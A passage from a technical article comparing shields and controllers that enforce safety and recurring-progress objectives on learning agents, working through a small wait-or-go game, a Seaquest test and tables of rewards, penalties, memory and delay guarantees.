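| Learning agent without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent with the original shield, inactive where its rules conflict | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with the repaired shield | 100% | −765 |
| One fixed strategy for the repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |

The last two rows show the disadvantage of committing to a single strategy. Both controllers obeyed the rules throughout, but the fixed strategy did not adjust to changes in the price of electricity, while the agent could pump when electricity was cheap.

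In the other test, an agent steers a submarine in the video game Seaquest. The submarine must never run out of oxygen and should keep reaching divers at different depths. The specification assumes that each step under water uses one unit of oxygen, but during the test this rises to two once the supply falls to 48 units. The repair allows for the faster rate and drops the requirements to rescue divers in two of the depth zones. With the repaired shield, the submarine never ran out of oxygen in any test episode, and the average reward was 59. A shield computed in advance for the faster rate also had no failures and scored 76, while the original shield almost always failed.

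Despite the title, these shields keep progress possible but don't force it. Georgescu and colleagues state that the shield blocks an action only if it breaks a safety rule or leaves the winning region, and doesn't enforce the recurring goals. In Seaquest they measured success by oxygen alone, so an agent could comply perfectly without ever rescuing a diver. The repair ensures that the remaining goals are achievable, which is necessary for any shield that enforces them. Since GR(1) specifications can be turned into parity games, a designer could compute a template from the repaired specification and use STARs to enforce those goals.

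### Is the choice of commitment arbitrary?

All these shields impose a limit that the specification doesn't contain, such as a counter of 20 or a γ of 0.1. Any shield that enforces progress in the wait-or-go game must impose such a limit.

The designer can nevertheless base the choice on evidence, since Wen and colleagues' table shows what each increase in the limit gains and how much computation it needs. With STARs, the user can set γ while the agent is running, keeping it low while the battery is full and raising it when the charge drops. Anand and colleagues point out that, for a discounted reward, starting with a low γ and raising it later gives nearly the full reward as well as frequent visits.

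However, the same value of their parameter γ leads to different delays for different agents and maps, so the user has to find a suitable value by simulation. The parameter also gives only a weak worst-case bound when the agent has to pass through several live groups on the way to the target, because each group can delay the agent up to K times and these delays can multiply. With K = 190 and three groups, the product is almost 7 million. If the application has a firm deadline, the designer should use a counter instead.

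## Where the approaches disagree, tested on one small game

The wait-or-go game is small enough that we can calculate exactly how each approach handles the same agent. Suppose each wait at w earns a reward of 1, while going to g and returning earn nothing. The agent waits whenever the rule in force allows it, so its reward conflicts directly with the Büchi objective. Blocking the wait has weight 1 here, rather than 2 as in the earlier example.

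This agent leaves w only when a rule forces it to, so the mean penalty equals the number of deliveries per move. Each delivery takes two moves that earn nothing, and all other moves are waits. In the long run, therefore,

average reward = 1 − 2 × mean penalty.

More frequent deliveries reduce this agent's reward, whichever approach forces them. The approaches differ in how they distribute the waits, how much memory they need and what they guarantee.

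### Calculations for an agent that prefers to wait

A safety shield blocks nothing in this game, and neither does a nonblocking supervisor, because g always remains reachable. The agent waits forever, earns 1 per move and never makes a delivery.

Under S₈, which allows at most eight waits in a row, each round has eight waits, one move to g and one move back. In general, Sₖ gives an average reward of k/(k + 2) and a mean penalty of 1/(k + 2), so S₈ gives 0.8 and 0.1. The counter of Bernet and colleagues produces S₈ with a limit of 9 and S₀ with its default limit of 1.

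Under the rule "wait at most n times before the nth delivery", the average reward after m deliveries is (m + 1)/(m + 5), and the average penalty is 2/(m + 5), half the earlier figure because the weight is lower. As m grows, the reward tends to 1 and the penalty to 0, but the rule needs infinite memory. Bouyer and colleagues describe a nearly identical game with rewards, in which a finite-memory controller can also get close to an average of 1 but never reach it.

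The strategies that follow the live group {w→g} are exactly the winning ones, because every infinite play of this game visits w infinitely often. But the live group never forbids a particular wait, because no finite history breaks its condition. An agent that keeps waiting until one does will therefore wait forever, and the resulting infinite play breaks the condition.

STARs turn the live group into a rule for each step. After n waits in a row, this agent waits again with probability 1/(1 + γn), unless the threshold θ removes one of the two actions. With γ = 0.028 and θ = 0.05, the agent waits 8.03 times on average before each delivery, so its reward is 8.03/10.03, or about 0.8.

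Finally, suppose the robot must go with probability at least ε at every visit to w. It then waits (1 − ε)/ε times on average, and a round takes (1 + ε)/ε moves. The average reward is (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is 0.8 for ε = 1/9. Dräger and colleagues would call this a randomised multi-strategy that blocks the wait with probability 1/9 at each visit. Its expected penalty per move is ε/(1 + ε) = 0.1.

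| Rule | Endless deliveries | Memory values | Mean penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only, or nonblocking | not guaranteed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Default counter (S₀) | in every run | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| At most 8 waits in a row (S₈) | in every run | 9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| At most n waits before the nth delivery | in every run | infinitely many | 0 | 1 |
| Live group {w→g} | in every run that follows it | depends on the strategy | blocks no single wait | 0 to 1, depending on the strategy |
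| STARs, γ = 0.028 | in every run | 680 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Go with probability at least 1/9 | with probability 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The penalties in the table are plain averages of the blocked weights. Bouyer and colleagues assign an infinite penalty to any losing play, so under their definition the safety shield would have the worst penalty instead of the best.

### Is freedom a set of behaviours or a price?

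If freedom is measured by the set of behaviours allowed, the live group is the best description because it includes every winning strategy. If it is measured by mean penalty, the growing limit is best, with a penalty of 0 compared with 0.1 for S₈. Neither the growing limit nor S₈ subsumes the other. S₈ allows eight waits before the first delivery, while the growing limit allows only one, but the growing limit allows nine waits before the ninth delivery, which S₈ forbids.

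The growing limit gives the highest average reward of the four approaches, but its early strictness greatly reduces the agent's discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever would earn 10. The agent earns 8.7 under S₈, 8.6 under STARs, 8.1 under the random rule and only 5.9 under the growing limit.

A designer can avoid this loss by allowing eight waits or n waits before the nth delivery, whichever is more. The new rule subsumes both S₈ and the growing limit. It has a mean penalty of 0 and a discounted score of 8.7. The mean penalty gives no reason to prefer it to the original growing limit, but inclusion does. However, inclusion gives no reason to stop at eight, since a minimum of nine waits would be more permissive still. It therefore makes sense to use a numerical measure to decide how much interference is acceptable and inclusion to reject rules that are stricter than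 necessary.

Bernet and colleagues suggest including every winning strategy up to a chosen memory size. The limit of eight waits can then be described by the behaviours it includes, because S₈ subsumes every winning strategy with nine or fewer memory values. But the designer still has to choose the memory size.

A worst-case penalty may be a poor guide to how often a shield interferes with a particular agent. For example, an agent that always waits five times and then goes already meets the objective without a shield.

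| Rule | Rounds the rule cuts short | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| S₈ | none | 0.71 |
| At most n waits before the nth delivery | only the first four | 0.71 |
| STARs, γ = 0.028 | 21% | 0.70 |
| Go with probability at least 1/9 | 45% | 0.64 |

S₈, STARs and the random rule have the same mean penalty for the agent that always waits, but only S₈ leaves this agent alone. STARs and the random rule start intervening before a delay is long, so they also interrupt an agent that would have gone anyway.

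The right measure depends on what the freedom is for. If each intervention disturbs an operator, the measure should penalise interventions, and a benchmark should count them for several agents with different habits. If engineers will add objectives later, the set of allowed behaviours matters more, and the benchmark should add a second objective and count how often the controller can still meet both. Anand and colleagues ran a test of this kind for strategy templates but didn't measure interventions, while Avni and colleagues measured interventions but didn't add objectives. Running both tests on the same games would show whether a shield that interferes less also lets the controller meet added objectives more often.

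### Must every run make progress, or almost every run?

The random rule allows a play in which the robot waits forever, though this play has probability 0. If it counts, the rule's worst-case penalty is infinite instead of 0.1. No experiment can settle which figure is right, because nobody will ever observe that play.

An experiment can, however, measure long finite delays. S₈, STARs and the random rule all make a delivery about once every ten moves, but their delays vary by very different amounts:

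| Rule | 9 or more waits | 20 or more waits | Most waits possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₈ | never | never | 8 |
| STARs, γ = 0.028 | 40% of rounds | 1.1% of rounds | 679 |
| Go with probability at least 1/9 | 35% of rounds | 9.5% of rounds | no limit |

The 35% figure is (8/9)⁹. STARs exceed eight waits slightly more often than the random rule, but rarely by much, because each wait makes going more likely. In a run with 1,000 deliveries, the longest delay is more likely than not to reach 25 waits under STARs and 61 under the random rule.

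The two rules have the same average reward if ε = 1/(k + 1). The probability that the random rule waits more than k times is then (k/(k + 1))^(k+1). This probability rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows and ε shrinks to match.

The random rule has the advantage of needing no memory. A deterministic controller with M memory values can earn at most (M − 1)/(M + 1) on average while meeting the objective, so it needs 99 values to average 0.98. The random rule reaches the same average with ε = 1/99. Avoiding memory hardly matters in this game, since 99 values fit into seven bits, but it can matter more in a parity game that needs many counters.

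If a regulator or customer requires a guarantee for every run, the designer should use a counter or STARs. If a guarantee with probability 1 is enough, a benchmark should compare the random rule with both at the same average reward, and report the longest delays and memory use of each.

### When does the obligation fall due?

The Büchi objective puts no limit on the delay before the next delivery. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) calls this a weakness of classical liveness, because a system can satisfy the objective and still be unsatisfactory in practice. It discusses two stronger versions, one that sets a fixed limit on the delay and the finitary objective, which only requires that some limit exist.

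The choice between these versions changes which rules are correct:

| Rule | No deadline | Some fixed limit | At most 8 waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₈ | correct | correct | correct |
| STARs, γ = 0.028 | correct | correct | incorrect |
| At most n waits before the nth delivery | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| Go with probability at least 1/9 | correct with probability 1 | incorrect | incorrect |

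The growing limit fails the finitary version because the agent's delays grow without bound. The random rule fails it with probability 1. Each round has the same positive chance of containing at least 100 waits, so delays that long almost surely recur forever, and the same is true for any other length.

With a firm deadline of eight waits, S₈ is the greatest winning strategy, so the designer has no reason to consider the others. The random rule could only approximate S₈. Limiting delays of nine or more waits to 1% of rounds would require an ε of about 0.4, which would lower the average reward from 0.8 to 0.43.

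A deadline also makes the rule easier to check. Under S₈, a ninth wait in a row proves that something has gone wrong. Under the random rule, nine waits in a row are normal. A hundred in a row has a probability of about 1 in 130,000, so it would be strong evidence of a fault but not proof.

If the specification sets no deadline, the growing limit is also reasonable, but deliveries become rare under it. In the first 100,000 moves, the waiting agent makes 10,000 deliveries under S₈ and 444 under the growing limit.

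A controller that can win a parity game may still be unable to meet any deadline. *Window Parity Games* (2016) gives a game that the controller wins under the parity objective but loses under every time-bounded version the paper considers. Suppose a robot develops a fault (priority 1), waits for a technician (priority 2), and is repaired (priority 0) before the next fault occurs. The environment decides how long the technician takes. The controller wins if the technician never comes, because only priority 2 recurs, and also if repairs keep happening, because priority 0 recurs. But the environment can make each repair take longer than the last, so no time limit holds. The counters of Bernet and colleagues still work here because they count visits to odd priorities instead of steps.

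Where a deadline is possible, a longer one takes more computation. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* gives an algorithm for games with n vertices and a deadline of d steps that runs in time of order n²d, compared with n²d² before. Doubling the deadline therefore doubles the estimated running time instead of quadrupling it.

A benchmark that compares the approaches on this question has to record the whole distribution of times between goal visits. Anand and colleagues counted visits over 100,000 steps in their FactoryBot experiments. On the wait-or-go game, that count would be about 10,000 for S₈, STARs and the random rule, so it could not show whether every round meets the deadline or a third of them miss it.

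### Is the environment hostile or random?

The environment makes no choices in the wait-or-go game, so we add a door between w and g to compare the approaches on this question. Each attempt to go takes one move, which leads to g if the door is open and back to w if it is shut.

If an opponent controls the door, the winning region is empty, so a shield that must win in every run cannot start. A nonblocking supervisor would still permit every move.

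If the door is instead open with probability 1/2 at each attempt, the controller can win almost surely. Here S₈ limits the waits between attempts. Each delivery takes two attempts on average, with eight waits before each attempt, plus one move back from g. The agent's average reward is therefore 16/19, or about 0.84. The random rule with ε = 1/9 gives the same average.

The counter no longer guarantees a delivery in every run, since the door may stay shut. It now gives the same kind of guarantee as the random rule, but long delays are still less common. The robot waits at least 50 times between deliveries in 1.6% of rounds under S₈ and in 4.8% under the random rule.

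The counter has its full advantage again if the opponent cannot shut the door twice in a row. S₈ then guarantees a delivery after at most 16 waits, while the random rule still guarantees one only with probability 1.

Random choice becomes necessary when the robot and its opponent move at the same time. Suppose the opponent shuts one of two doors at each attempt, without seeing which one the robot chooses. As in the game with two robots and green cells, a fixed rule can fail every time, but a robot that tosses a fair coin gets through with probability 1/2 at each attempt. The robot can still use S₈ to decide when to try, and it needs the coin only to choose a door. Its average reward is then the same as with the random door.

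A counter is therefore the best choice against an opponent that moves in turn and cannot block progress forever. If both players move at once, the designer can use Anand and colleagues' templates. If the door is random and a rival robot is hostile, a stochastic game can model both.

A benchmark should run each shield twice on the same graph, once with random doors and once against an opponent that searches for the longest delay. This would show how much reward a designer loses by preparing for an opponent that does not exist, and how much longer the delays become if the designer wrongly assumes the doors are random. The designer also needs records from the real system, because if a jammed door tends to stay jammed, a model that treats each attempt as independent will underestimate the delays under all these rules.
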